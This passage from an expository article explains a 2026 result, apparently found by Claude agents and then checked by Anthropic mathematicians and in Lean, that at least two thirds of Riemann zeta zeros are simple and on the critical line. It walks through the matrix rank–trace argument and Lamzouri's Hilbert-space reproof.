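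The transcripts show almost exactly when each of these steps happened, but less about how Claude came up with the ideas. The exported record leaves out Claude's private reasoning, and both key arguments appeared right after long periods with no visible output. Claude wrote the explanatory notes in the published transcripts afterwards, from the same record.

### Was it a retreat to an easier goal?

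Live Science reports that the team felt it had hit a brick wall and "set sights on a more realistic objective". Scientific American also reports that Claude quickly gave up on the hypothesis and turned to a similar-sounding question. Alpöge and Furman give a different order of events. They write that the search was directed at proportions of zeros only after the claim of one half had survived its first reviewers. E2 was looking for a bound on off-line zeros, in a campaign still aimed at the hypothesis.

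The transcript mostly supports them, but it also shows that a theorem about proportions was already a possible by-product. One of the many questions in E2's instructions was whether its method could reproduce Selberg's theorem that a positive proportion of the zeros lie on the line. Claude had added that a new kind of proof would be very valuable even if the constant was worse. At that point, nobody had given up on proving the hypothesis to pursue such a theorem.

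The step from one half to two thirds, on the other hand, was deliberate. Sumner asked Claude for two thirds, then told it four minutes later that it was still expected to solve the Riemann hypothesis.

### The human checks and the Lean proof

After the session, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, the two Anthropic mathematicians, checked the argument independently, shortened it and compared it with the earlier literature. The first version of their paper, dated 10 August, listed Claude as the only author. The next day's version, Claude (2026), credits them with independently re-deriving the argument. By 21 August their own names were on the paper, and they take responsibility for its content.

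Alpöge and Furman both work for the company that made Claude, so the opinions of outside experts mattered. Brian Conrey, who set the 1989 record for zeros on the line, and Daniel Goldston, who co-wrote several of the papers the proof depends on, read the manuscript at short notice and sent comments. Alpöge and Furman thank them for a careful reading but name only themselves as having verified the proof.

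The strongest check of the proof was done by computer. Claude and Eric Easley, an Anthropic employee, translated the argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean version accompanied the first paper, six days after the second agent had finished. It covers the basic two-thirds result, the 67.25% bound, and the results for Dirichlet L-functions.

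A Lean proof is only as good as the statement it proves, so a person still has to confirm that the statement means what it should. Here that is fairly easy. The main theorem says that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a height $T_0$ such that, for all $T\ge T_0$,

$$\left(\tfrac23-\varepsilon\right)N(T,2T)\;\le\;N_0^s(T,2T).$$

$N(T,2T)$ is the number of zeros with heights between $T$ and $2T$, counted with multiplicity, and $N_0^s(T,2T)$ is the number of those that are simple and on the critical line. Both definitions use the zeta function already in Mathlib, the mathematics library built by Lean users, so Claude could not have substituted a more convenient function of its own.

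The theorem has no hypotheses beyond those in its statement. The Lean code proves the facts that the paper takes from the literature, such as the explicit formula. Some of that work came from an existing Lean project on the prime number theorem. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It also passes a tool called comparator, which checks it against a separate copy of the statement written using only Mathlib.

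## The proof Claude found

To avoid the negative terms in the pair correlation sum, Claude built a matrix of real numbers whose squared entries add up to the same total. The matrix's properties also limit how many zeros can be off the line or repeated.

From here on, $N$ is the number of zeros with heights between $T$ and $2T$, counted with multiplicity, and "about" means up to an error that is negligible compared with $N$ when $T$ is large.

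### What the proof needs from linear algebra

A matrix is a table of numbers. The ones in this proof are square and symmetric, meaning that the entry in row $j$ and column $k$ equals the entry in row $k$ and column $j$. Multiplying a matrix by a vector (a list of numbers) gives another vector. A symmetric matrix with $d$ rows has $d$ perpendicular directions in which multiplication only rescales a vector or reverses it, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues. For example, the matrix

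$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns $(1,1)$ into $(3,3)$ and $(1,-1)$ into $(-1,1)$, so its eigenvalues are 3 and −1. Four numbers matter for the proof:

- The trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. It equals the sum of the eigenvalues, here $1+1=3-1=2$.
- The sum of the squares of all the entries, written $\|M\|^2$, equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, here $1+4+4+1=9+1=10$.
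- The rank is the number of eigenvalues that are not zero, here 2.
- The positive index is the number of positive eigenvalues, here 1.

One can calculate the trace and the sum of squares without finding any eigenvalues, and for Claude's matrix both can be calculated from the primes. The rank and the positive index are harder to determine, but they are the ones connected with the number of zeros on the line.

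### From Weil's form to a matrix

For a zero $\rho=\beta+i\gamma$, let $\tau_\rho=(\rho-\frac12)/i$. If the zero is on the critical line, this is simply its height $\gamma$. If not, $\tau_\rho=\gamma-i(\beta-\frac12)$ is a complex number, and the zero's partner across the line has the complex conjugate of it. Weil's form takes a test function $f$ with Fourier transform $\hat f$ and gives

$$W(f)=\sum_\rho \hat f(\tau_\rho)\,\overline{\hat f(\overline{\tau_\rho})}.$$

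A zero on the line contributes $|\hat f(\gamma)|^2$, which is never negative, while a pair of zeros off the line contributes twice the real part of a complex number, which can be negative. The explicit formula expresses the sum of these contributions in terms of the primes.

There is also a version $W(f,g)$ for two functions. Given a family $f_1,\dots,f_d$, the matrix with $W(f_j,f_k)$ in row $j$ and column $k$ is symmetric. Alpöge and Furman start from one smooth window and make about $N$ copies of it, modified so that their Fourier transforms peak at equally spaced heights from $T$ to $2T$. The spacing is the typical gap between zeros, so there are about as many functions as zeros.

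Each zero now has a vector $v_\rho$, which lists the values of these Fourier transforms at $\tau_\rho$. Its large entries come from the functions that peak near the zero's height. After rescaling, and leaving out zeros far outside the range, the matrix is

$$G=\sum_\rho v_\rho v_\rho^{\mathsf T},$$

where $vv^{\mathsf T}$ is the matrix with $v_jv_k$ in row $j$ and column $k$, and a zero of multiplicity $m$ appears $m$ times in the sum.

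The spacing has another advantage. If one multiplies the vectors of two zeros entry by entry and adds up the products, the result is, apart from errors near the ends of the range,

$$v_\rho\cdot v_{\rho'}=K(z),$$

where $K$ is the kernel from Montgomery's method and $z$ is the complex difference between the two zeros, measured in typical gaps. This gives both of the totals that the proof needs. The trace of $v_\rho v_\rho^{\mathsf T}$ is $v_\rho\cdot v_\rho=K(0)=1$ for every zero, on the line or off it, so the trace of $G$ is about $N$. The sum of the squared entries is

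$$\|G\|^2=\sum_{\rho,\rho'}(v_\rho\cdot v_{\rho'})^2=\sum_{\rho,\rho'}K(z)^2,$$

which is the pair correlation sum, about $C\cdot N$. As before, $C$ is 4/3 for the flat window and 1.32750 for the best one.

### Positive and negative directions

A zero on the line has a real vector $v$. For any real vector $x$, $x^{\mathsf T}(vv^{\mathsf T})x$ equals $(v\cdot x)^2$, which is never negative, so the zero contributes one positive direction and no negative one. A pair of zeros off the line has the vectors $a+ib$ and $a-ib$, with $a$ and $b$ real. Their matrices add up to $2(aa^{\mathsf T}-bb^{\mathsf T})$, which has one positive direction and one negative.

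Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* (2026), Claude's account of the work, gives a formula for the eigenvalues of a pair of zeros off the line with no other zeros nearby. For simple zeros and the flat window, the eigenvalues are $1+A$ and $1-A$, where $A=\frac{\sinh 2\pi h}{2\pi h}$ and $h$ is each zero's distance from the line, measured in typical gaps. The table compares such pairs with zeros on the line.

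| Isolated zeros | Number, with multiplicity | Eigenvalues | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple zero on the line | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double zero on the line | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Off-line pair, extremely close to the line | 2 | 2 and 0, nearly | 4, nearly |
| Off-line pair, 1/4 gap from the line | 2 | 2.47 and −0.47 | 6.3 |
| Off-line pair, 1/2 gap from the line | 2 | 4.68 and −2.68 | 29.0 |

If all zeros were isolated, each off-line pair would contribute at least 4 to the total $\|G\|^2\approx\frac43N$, so there could be only a few such pairs. But the vectors of nearby zeros overlap, which changes the eigenvalues, and the contributions of two off-line pairs can nearly cancel. We therefore can't assume that each pair separately adds at least 4 to the total.

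Suppose there are $k$ pieces, counting each distinct zero on the line and each off-line pair as one. Each piece has one vector that gives its positive direction, $v$ for a zero on the line and $a$ for a pair. Any space with more than $k$ dimensions contains a nonzero $x$ perpendicular to all of these vectors, and $x^{\mathsf T}Gx$ is zero or negative for that $x$. So $G$ has at most $k$ positive eigenvalues, however much the pieces overlap.

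This way of counting goes back to Bombieri's *Remarks on Weil's quadratic functional in the theory of prime numbers, I* (2000). Assuming that only finitely many zeros are off the line, he proved that a large enough finite piece of Weil's form has exactly half as many negative eigenvalues as there are such zeros. Ye, in *Zeros of the Riemann zeta function on the critical line* (2026), credits him with the argument for positive eigenvalues as well. Alpöge and Furman credit him with the negative count and say they know of no earlier work that combines the rank and the positive index with the pair correlation sum.

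### The first result, one half

The first agent's argument needs only the positive index and the two totals. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a matrix with positive trace has at least $(\text{trace})^2/\|G\|^2$ positive eigenvalues. With the flat window this is

$$\frac{N^2}{\frac43N}=\frac34N.$$

Let $s$ be the number of distinct zeros on the line and $p$ the number of off-line pairs. Each of these pieces supplies at most one positive eigenvalue, so $s+p\ge\frac34N$. But a pair takes up two of the $N$ zeros, so $s+2p\le N$. Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second gives

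$$s\;\ge\;2\cdot\tfrac34N-N=\tfrac12N.$$

This argument loses precision because Cauchy–Schwarz is an equality only when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Here they would all have to be 4/3, but an isolated simple zero gives an eigenvalue of 1, and an isolated double zero or off-line pair gives a positive eigenvalue of at least 2.

### The rank–trace inequality

To get two thirds, split $G$ into two matrices. Let $P$ be the part that comes from simple zeros on the line and $Q$ the part that comes from all the other zeros. Let $b$ be the number of pieces in $Q$, counting each distinct multiple zero on the line as one piece and each off-line pair as one piece. Then $Q$ has at most $b$ positive eigenvalues. The rank–trace inequality is

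$$\operatorname{rank}P\;\ge\;2\operatorname{tr}P+4\operatorname{tr}Q-4b-\|P+Q\|^2.$$

It holds for any symmetric $P$ and $Q$ where $P$ has no negative eigenvalues and $Q$ has at most $b$ positive ones. It does not involve zeros or primes.

Suppose first that $P$ and $Q$ are both diagonal. Take one position on the diagonal, with entry $p\ge0$ in $P$ and $q$ in $Q$, and let $x=p+q$.

- If $q>0$, then $(x-2)^2\ge0$ gives $x^2\ge4x-4\ge2p+4q-4$. At most $b$ positions are like this.
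- If $q\le0$ and $p>0$, then $(x-1)^2\ge0$ gives $x^2\ge2x-1\ge2p+4q-1$. The number of such positions is at most the rank of $P$.
- If $q\le0$ and $p=0$, then $x^2\ge0\ge2p+4q$.

Adding these up over the diagonal gives $\|P+Q\|^2\ge2\operatorname{tr}P+4\operatorname{tr}Q-\operatorname{rank}P-4b$, which is the inequality rearranged.

In general $P$ and $Q$ do not have the same perpendicular directions. *67% of the zeroes are on the line*, a five-page note for experts that Anthropic's mathematicians produced, deals with this by rotating $Q$ while keeping $P$ fixed. A rotation leaves the eigenvalues of $Q$ unchanged, so the only term it affects is $\|P+Q\|^2$. The inequality is hardest to satisfy when that term is smallest, and at that point the directions of $P$ and $Q$ turn out to line up. One can then write both matrices as diagonal ones, and the argument above applies. (The Claude paper's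 main proof uses an inequality of von Neumann about products of matrices instead.)

Now apply the inequality to the zeros. Since $\operatorname{tr}P+\operatorname{tr}Q=\operatorname{tr}G$, it becomes

$$\operatorname{rank}P\;\ge\;4\operatorname{tr}G-2\,(\operatorname{tr}P+2b)-\|G\|^2.$$

The trace of $P$ is at most the number of simple zeros on the line, and each piece of $Q$ accounts for at least two further zeros, so $\operatorname{tr}P+2b$ is at most about $N$. Putting in the two totals gives

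$$\operatorname{rank}P\;\ge\;4N-2N-CN=(2-C)N.$$

The rank of $P$ cannot exceed the number of simple zeros on the line, because each contributes a single vector. So the proportion of zeros that are simple and on the line is at least $2-C$, which is 2/3 for the flat window and 67.25% for the best one.

### An example with six zeros

Suppose there are four simple zeros and one double zero, all on the line and far enough apart for their vectors to be perpendicular. In suitable coordinates, $G$ is the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2. Its trace is 6, the number of zeros counted with multiplicity. The squares of its entries sum to $1+1+1+1+4=8$, which is 4/3 of the trace.

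The four 1s make up $P$, with trace 4, and the 2 makes up $Q$, with trace 2 and $b=1$. The right side of the rank–trace inequality is

$$2\cdot4+4\cdot2-4\cdot1-8=8+8-4-8=4,$$

which is exactly the number of simple zeros and 2/3 of the total. On the same matrix, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives at least $36/8=4.5$ positive eigenvalues and so $2\cdot4.5-6=3$ zeros on the line, one half of the total.

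Replacing the double zero with an off-line pair extremely close to the line hardly changes the matrix, so Claude could group multiple zeros with off-line pairs in $Q$. This regrouping extended the two-thirds bound to simple zeros. It does not weaken the bound, because a multiple zero, like a pair, contributes one positive direction and accounts for at least two of the $N$ zeros.

The same split gives the bound for distinct zeros. If $s$ now stands for the number of simple zeros on the line, the rank–trace inequality implies $3s+4b\ge(4-C)N$. Subtracting $s+2b\le N$ gives $2(s+b)\ge(3-C)N$. The number of distinct zeros is at least $s+b$, and therefore at least $\frac{3-C}{2}N$. This is 5/6 of the total for the flat window and 83.62% for the best one. In the example it is five out of six.

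The second agent also tested the inequality on actual zeros of the zeta function, using the 868 with heights between 1000 and 2000, all on the critical line. With a full-width window, the inequality guaranteed between 61% and 63% of them, depending on how the window was smoothed, and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument guaranteed 38% to 40%. Both figures fall short of their limits because the sum of squares at these heights is still somewhat more than 4/3 of the trace. Anthropic warns that nobody has independently verified the mathematics in this record, but the theorem does not depend on the test.

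Alpöge and Furman apply the same argument to the derivative of $\xi(s)$, a version of the zeta function with extra factors that make its functional equation symmetric. The sum of squares is smaller for $\xi'$, and they find that at least 85.8% of its zeros are simple and on the critical line, up from the previous figure of 79.9%.

### Why the method cannot tell two thirds from all

Even when every zero is simple and on the line, the two totals may guarantee only two thirds of them. For example, six such zeros could form three close pairs, with the pairs far apart from one another. If the two zeros in each pair are about 0.55 of a typical gap apart, their vectors overlap by $K=0.577$, and the pair has eigenvalues 1.577 and 0.423. The trace of the whole matrix is then 6 and the sum of squares is 8. Four simple zeros and a double one give the same totals, so the totals guarantee only four simple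 zeros.

Alpöge and Furman write that "Nothing in the method distinguishes between" two thirds of the zeros and all of them. The totals do rule out a much larger share of bad zeros. For example, if every zero belonged to an off-line pair, $P$ would be zero and the rank–trace inequality would force $\|G\|^2$ to be at least $2N$, but it is only about $\frac43N$.

More information about the eigenvalues would help. In the two six-zero examples, the cubes of the eigenvalues also have the same sum, 12, but the fourth powers add up to 20 for the arrangement with a double zero and 18.7 for the three couples. Nobody can calculate the sum of fourth powers for $G$ with a full-width window, because it depends on unproved conjectures about primes. Alpöge and Furman calculate that the value those conjectures predict would raise the proportion to 13/18, or 72.2%. The predicted values for all higher powers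 together would raise it to 100%. Without such information, they put the limit for windows of this width at about 68.2%.

Even 100% would not prove the Riemann hypothesis, because exceptions whose share tends to zero do not change the two totals to leading order. Alpöge and Furman write that the method also cannot prove it because the facts it relies on hold for the Davenport–Heilbronn and Epstein zeta functions too, which Claude's agents used as controls. This fits poorly with their appendix, which reports that one averaging step failed for those controls. If the appendix is right, this second reason is weaker, but the first is enough.

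### What makes the paper hard to read

Lamzouri calls the argument "technically intricate" and says that its main mechanism is "not immediately transparent". The reader has to follow Weil's form, the counting of positive directions, a matrix inequality and an average over primes, and see how they fit together, before reaching any statement about zeros. This is more of an obstacle than length, since the Claude paper fits the central calculation into one line of its introduction and the expert note proves the bound for zeros on the critical line in five pages.

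The choice of $P$ and $Q$ also makes the proof harder to follow. The paper first defines $P$ using all the zeros on the line and proves several facts about that split. The final proof moves the multiple zeros to the other side, so the reader has to check which of those facts still hold. The paper explains the coefficients 2 and 4 in one dense sentence about multiplicities, and gives the arrangement of zeros for which the bound is exact only after the proof.

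Alpöge and Furman also calculate the sum of squares from the primes themselves, although Baluyot and colleagues had already published the corresponding formula. The calculation splits into six terms. Only two contribute to the answer, but the other four also need estimates.

Much of the remaining work comes from making the matrix finite. The identity $v_\rho\cdot v_{\rho'}=K(z)$ is exact only with infinitely many test functions, spread over all heights. With finitely many, it fails near $T$ and $2T$, and zeros outside the range also affect the entries. Zeros far from the line make this worse, because the Fourier transforms can be very large there. Alpöge and Furman therefore smooth the ends of the window, extend the range by $\sqrt T$ on each side, and put the more distant zeros in a separate matrix, which they prove is negligible. These steps don't affect the final percentage.

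## Lamzouri's proof step by step

Lamzouri gave up on the Claude paper after a couple of hours because, as he told Live Science, it was too complicated and "not human". He turned to the articles Claude had drawn on. Live Science does not list them, but the introduction to the Claude paper gives the source of each ingredient. Alpöge and Furman attribute the total of the pair correlation sum to Aryan and to Baluyot and colleagues. They credit Goldston and Suriajaya with isolating the remaining obstacle, the negative terms that come from zeros off the line.

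Those articles already contain most of a proof. The missing part is an inequality relating the whole sum to the number of zeros that are simple and on the line. The Claude paper gets one by building a matrix from Weil's form and applying the rank–trace inequality. Lamzouri proved one directly, for any symmetric collection of points in the complex plane.

### The inequality

Let $Z$ be a finite collection of complex numbers, in which a number may appear more than once. Write $|Z|$ for the number of elements, counted with multiplicity. Suppose $Z$ is symmetric under complex conjugation, so that whenever it contains $x+iy$ it also contains $x-iy$, with the same multiplicity. Choose a window as in Montgomery's method, but one that is never negative, and let $K$ be its kernel. Then

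$$\text{number of simple real elements of }Z\;\ge\;2|Z|-\sum_{z,s\in Z}K(z-s)^2.$$

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of elements, including each element paired with itself. The inequality has no error term and does not involve primes or the zeta function.

If all the elements are real, this is just Montgomery's argument, which discards every pair that does not coincide.

That step fails when some elements are not real, because the terms are then what Ye calls "algebraic squares at complex arguments", which can be negative. Lamzouri instead shows that the whole sum is the squared length of a certain function, and that this length can be small only if many elements are simple and real.

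### Turning points into waves

The proof takes place in a Hilbert space, which is a space of functions where lengths and angles make sense, as they do for arrows in ordinary space. The functions here are defined on the window's interval, from $-1/2$ to $1/2$. The inner product of two of them is

$$\langle \varphi,\psi\rangle=\int_{-1/2}^{1/2}\varphi(u)\,\overline{\psi(u)}\,du,$$

and the squared length of $\varphi$ is $\|\varphi\|^2=\langle\varphi,\varphi\rangle$. Two functions are perpendicular if their inner product is zero.

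Let $\eta$ be the square root of the window, so that $\int\eta^2=1$. (This is why the window may not be negative.) Lamzouri attaches to each element $z$ of the collection the function

$$f_z(u)=\eta(u)\,e^{-2\pi i u z}.$$

For real $z$, this is a wave that completes $z$ turns as $u$ crosses the interval, and $\eta$ sets its amplitude. If $z=x+iy$ is not real, an extra factor $e^{2\pi uy}$ makes the wave grow steadily from one end of the interval to the other. The wave for the conjugate $x-iy$ shrinks at the same rate.

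The inner product of two waves brings back the kernel:

$$\langle f_z,f_s\rangle=\int\eta(u)^2e^{-2\pi iu(z-\bar s)}\,du=K(z-\bar s).$$

The wave of a real element has length 1 because $K(0)=1$. The waves of two real elements are nearly perpendicular when the elements are far apart and nearly parallel when they are very close.

For a conjugate pair $z,\bar z$, Lamzouri replaces the two waves by $g_z$, which is half their sum, and $h_z$, which is their difference divided by $2i$. The original waves are then

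$$f_z=g_z+i\,h_z\quad\text{and}\quad f_{\bar z}=g_z-i\,h_z.$$

In absolute value, $g_z$ is $\eta(u)\cosh(2\pi uy)$ and $h_z$ is $\eta(u)\,|\sinh(2\pi uy)|$. Since $\cosh^2-\sinh^2=1$ at every point, the difference of the squared lengths is simply the integral of the window:

$$\|g_z\|^2-\|h_z\|^2=1.$$

Both lengths grow very quickly as the pair moves away from the real axis, but this difference never changes.

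The next step combines all the waves into one function of two variables,

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{z\in Z}f_z(u)\,f_z(v).$$

To find its squared length, multiply $F$ by its complex conjugate and integrate over $u$ and $v$. Each ordered pair $z,s$ contributes one factor $K(z-\bar s)$ from the integral over $u$ and the same factor again from the integral over $v$. Because $Z$ is symmetric, letting $\bar s$ run through it gives the same list as letting $s$ run through it. Therefore

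$$\iint|F(u,v)|^2\,du\,dv=\sum_{z,s\in Z}K(z-s)^2.$$

The left side is the integral of a function that is never negative, so the sum on the right cannot be negative, even if many of its terms are.

Live Science reports that Lamzouri bypassed much of the complicated mathematics by "adding a certain constraint on the equations", but doesn't specify the constraint. It can't be an extra assumption about the zeros, because his theorem is unconditional. It may be one of the two conditions behind the last formula, that the kernel is a square and that the collection is symmetric. The squared kernel seems the likelier reading, because the mathematician chooses it, while the symmetry follows from the functional equation. But the Claude paper also uses $K^2$ and the same symmetry, so neither condition alone explains the shortcut, which comes mostly from how Lamzouri measures $F$.

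### Three nested spaces

Suppose the collection has $n$ simple real elements, $r$ distinct real elements of multiplicity two or more, and $k$ distinct conjugate pairs. In terms of these,

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x}m_x f_x(u)f_x(v)+2\sum_{z}m_z\bigl(g_z(u)g_z(v)-h_z(u)h_z(v)\bigr),$$

where the first sum runs over the distinct real elements, the second takes one element from each pair, and $m$ is the multiplicity. Everything has a plus sign except the $h_z$.

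Lamzouri now sorts the waves into three spaces, each inside the next:

- $U$ consists of all combinations of the $f_x$ for multiple real elements and the $g_z$ for conjugate pairs.
- $V$ consists of all combinations of those functions and the $f_x$ for simple real elements.
- $W$ consists of all combinations of those functions and the $h_z$.

Exponentials with different exponents are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. Therefore $U$ has exactly $r+k$ dimensions and $V$ has exactly $n+r+k$. Lamzouri (2026) notes this independence in *Isolated zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, a follow-up paper that begins from the same construction.

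The next step is to choose an orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular functions $\psi_1,\psi_2,\dots$ of length 1 whose combinations fill the space. The basis starts with functions that fill $U$, then adds more to fill $V$, and then more to fill $W$. Replacing $u$ by $-u$ in any of the waves $f_x$, $g_z$ and $h_z$ gives its complex conjugate. The basis functions can be chosen to have the same property, which makes every inner product between a wave and a basis function a real number, so its square is never negative.

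The inner product $\langle\varphi,\psi_j\rangle$ is the component of $\varphi$ in the direction $\psi_j$. Two standard facts about components carry most of the proof:

- If $\varphi$ lies in a space, the squares of its components along a basis of that space add up to exactly $\|\varphi\|^2$. This is Parseval's theorem, a version of Pythagoras's theorem with more directions.
- If $\varphi$ lies partly outside the space, they add up to at most $\|\varphi\|^2$. This is Bessel's inequality.

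Each basis function also gives $F$ a coefficient, its component in the direction $\psi_j(u)\psi_j(v)$:

$$\alpha_j=\sum_x m_x\langle f_x,\psi_j\rangle^2+2\sum_z m_z\bigl(\langle g_z,\psi_j\rangle^2-\langle h_z,\psi_j\rangle^2\bigr).$$

The products $\psi_j(u)\psi_j(v)$ are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, so Bessel's inequality applies to $F$ as well:

$$\sum_j\alpha_j^2\;\le\;\iint|F|^2\,du\,dv=\sum_{z,s\in Z}K(z-s)^2.$$

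An upper bound for the pair correlation sum is therefore also an upper bound for the sum of the squared coefficients. It remains to show that this sum of squares is at least $2|Z|-n$.

### What the coefficients add up to

All the waves lie in $W$, so Parseval's theorem gives the total of the coefficients. A real element of multiplicity $m$ contributes $m$. A conjugate pair contributes $2m(\|g_z\|^2-\|h_z\|^2)$, which is $2m$, the number of elements in the pair counted with multiplicity. So

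$$\sum_j\alpha_j=|Z|.$$

How far the pairs lie from the real axis makes no difference to this total.

Now take only the coefficients that belong to $U$. The waves of the multiple real elements lie in $U$, so they contribute their full multiplicities. The functions $g_z$ also lie in $U$ and contribute $2m_z\|g_z\|^2$. The functions $h_z$ may lie partly in $U$, but by Bessel's inequality they subtract at most $2m_z\|h_z\|^2$. The simple real elements can only add something. Altogether,

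$$\sum_{U}\alpha_j\;\ge\;\sum_{\text{multiple }x}m_x+2\sum_z m_z\;\ge\;2(r+k).$$

Since $U$ has $r+k$ dimensions, its coefficients are at least 2 on average. Single coefficients can still be smaller.

The basis functions that extend $V$ to $W$ are perpendicular to everything in $V$, including every $f_x$ and $g_z$. This leaves only the subtracted terms in their coefficients, so the coefficients are all zero or negative.

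The order of the spaces matters because the bound for $U$ relies on each $g_z$ lying entirely inside $U$, where it can offset whatever part of $h_z$ is also there. If the proof started with the simple elements and added the $g_z$ afterwards, part of each $g_z$ could already lie in the first space, and the new directions might have coefficients averaging less than 2.

### Adding up the squares

The rest uses the fact that squares of real numbers are never negative.

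In $U$, expand $(\alpha-2)^2\ge0$ to get $\alpha^2\ge4\alpha-4$. Adding this over the $r+k$ directions gives

$$\sum_U\alpha_j^2\;\ge\;4\sum_U\alpha_j-4(r+k)\;\ge\;2\sum_U\alpha_j.$$

The second step holds because the coefficients in $U$ add up to at least $2(r+k)$, so the subtracted $4(r+k)$ is at most twice their sum.

For each coefficient $\alpha$ in the $n$ directions that extend $U$ to $V$, expanding $(\alpha-1)^2\ge0$ gives $\alpha^2\ge2\alpha-1$. The squares of these coefficients therefore add up to at least twice the sum of the coefficients, minus $n$.

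In the remaining directions $\alpha$ is zero or negative, so $\alpha^2\ge0\ge2\alpha$.

Adding the three ranges, and using the fact that all the coefficients add up to $|Z|$, gives

$$\sum_{z,s\in Z}K(z-s)^2\;\ge\;\sum_j\alpha_j^2\;\ge\;2|Z|-n,$$

and moving $n$ to the left gives the inequality.

The numbers 1 and 2 in the two squares are the coefficients of an isolated simple element and an isolated double one. The coefficients add up to $|Z|$. Spreading that total over many directions, with about 1 in each, keeps the sum of squares low, but only simple real elements provide such directions. For elements of multiplicity at least 2 and for conjugate pairs, the average coefficient per direction is at least 2.

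### Distinct elements

Small changes to the last step give a bound for distinct elements, of which there are $n+r+2k$. In $U$, keep the full estimate $4\sum_U\alpha_j-4(r+k)$. In the $n$ directions that extend $U$ to $V$, the coefficients add up to at most $n$. This is because the simple waves have length 1, the multiple elements and the $g_z$ no longer contribute, and the $h_z$ only subtract. The estimate $2\sum\alpha_j-n$ for those directions is therefore at least $4\sum\alpha_j-3n$. In the last range, $\alpha^2\ge4\alpha$. The three together give

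$$\sum_j\alpha_j^2\;\ge\;4|Z|-3n-4(r+k).$$

Every multiple real element and every conjugate pair accounts for at least two elements of the collection, so $|Z|\ge n+2r+2k$. Using this for one of the four copies of $|Z|$ turns the right side into at least $3|Z|-2(n+r+k)$. Therefore

$$n+r+k\;\ge\;\frac32|Z|-\frac12\sum_{z,s\in Z}K(z-s)^2.$$

The left side counts each conjugate pair once, although each pair has two distinct elements, so the left side is at most the number of distinct elements. Lamzouri derives two more inequalities from the same three spaces, and these inequalities lead to the estimates that are not in the Claude paper.

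### Two small collections

Take four simple real points and one double real point, all far enough apart for $K$ to be negligible between different points. With the flat window, for which $K(x)=\frac{\sin\pi x}{\pi x}$, five different whole numbers will do, because this kernel is exactly zero at every whole number except 0. The collection has $|Z|=6$. Each simple point contributes 1 to the sum and the double point contributes 4, for a total of 8. The inequality says that there are at least

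$$2\cdot6-8=4$$

simple real points, which is the true number. Nothing is lost at any step: the double point has coefficient 2, the simple points have coefficient 1, and both squares in the argument are zero. The bound for distinct points is also exact, since $\frac32\cdot6-\frac12\cdot8=5$.

This is the same arrangement as the six-zero example for Claude's matrix, and both inequalities give the same bound.

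The inequality gives a weaker bound when multiplicities are higher. If the double point were triple, then $|Z|=7$ and the sum would be $4+9=13$, so the inequality would guarantee only one of the four simple points. Like Claude's, it also gives a weaker bound when simple points are close together.

The second collection consists of 1, $i/4$ and $-i/4$, so it includes non-real points. It uses the same kernel and has $|Z|=3$, with one simple real point. The nine ordered pairs contribute as follows.

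| Pairs | Number | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Each point with itself | 3 | 3.00 |
| $i/4$ with $-i/4$, in either order | 2 | 4.29 |
| 1 with either of the other points, in either order | 4 | −0.25 |
| All pairs | 9 | 7.04 |

The four cross terms each have real part about $-0.063$, and their imaginary parts cancel. Montgomery's step would discard them as nonnegative, but here that would raise the total from 7.04 to 7.29, so the remaining terms would not give a lower bound for the sum. Symmetry is also needed, because without the point $-i/4$ the sum over the other two points would be about $1.87-0.07i$, which is not real and so cannot be compared with a number of points.

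Lamzouri's inequality still holds, because $2\cdot3-7.04=-1.04$ is below 1. The bound is useless here, since a number of points is never negative, but the example is small enough to follow every step. With the flat window, $g(u)=\cosh(\pi u/2)$ and $h(u)=-i\sinh(\pi u/2)$. Their squared lengths are 1.2325 and 0.2325, which differ by 1 as they should. Each of the three spaces adds one direction.

| Direction | Coefficient $\alpha$ | $\alpha^2$ | Lower bound used in the proof |
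|---|---|---|---|
| $U$, from $g$ | 2.468 | 6.093 | $2\alpha=4.937$ |
| Added by $V$, from the point 1 | 0.861 | 0.741 | $2\alpha-1=0.721$ |
| Added by $W$, from $h$ | −0.329 | 0.108 | $2\alpha=-0.658$ |
| Total | 3.000 | 6.942 | 5.000 |

The coefficients add up to 3, the size of the collection. Their squares add up to 6.94, slightly less than the 7.04 in the pair sum. The difference comes from the components of $F$ that mix two different directions, which Bessel's inequality leaves out. The lower bounds add up to $2|Z|-n=5$.

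Negative terms can be far larger than this. If the pair moves out to $2i$ and $-2i$ and the real point to 3, the four cross terms add up to about −860, but the two points of the pair are then so far apart that together they contribute about 260 million. A point can produce large negative terms with real points only if it is far from the real axis, and then it and its conjugate also produce a much larger positive term. With several conjugate pairs, the full proof is needed because the contributions of different pairs can nearly cancel, so this rough comparison is not enough.

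### From points back to zeros

To apply the inequality, Lamzouri turns each zero $\rho=\beta+i\gamma$ with height between 0 and $T$ into the point

$$z=i\left(\rho-\tfrac12\right)\frac{\log T}{2\pi}=\left(-\gamma+i\left(\beta-\tfrac12\right)\right)\frac{\log T}{2\pi}.$$

This turns the picture of the zeros on its side, so the critical line becomes the real axis, and rescales it so the typical gap between zeros is the unit of length. For $T=1000$ the scaling factor is about 1.1, so the lowest zero, at height 14.13, becomes the real number −15.54. A hypothetical zero at the same height with real part 0.6 would become $-15.54+0.11i$, and its partner across the critical line would become $-15.54-0.11i$.

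The points form a collection $Z_T$ with $N(T)$ elements. The functional equation guarantees that it is symmetric under conjugation, with equal multiplicities. A point is real exactly when its zero is on the critical line, and simple exactly when its zero is simple. The difference between two points is the complex difference between two zeros that already appears in the pair correlation sum. Therefore

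$$\text{simple zeros on the line up to }T\;\ge\;2N(T)-\sum_{\rho,\rho'}K\!\left(i(\rho-\rho')\frac{\log T}{2\pi}\right)^2.$$

This holds for every $T$. Its consequences as $T$ grows depend on the size of the sum. The theorem of Baluyot and colleagues gives that size, except for one detail.

### Removing the weight

Their theorem gives the total of a slightly different sum, in which each term is multiplied by the weight

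$$w=\frac{4}{4-(\rho-\rho')^2}.$$

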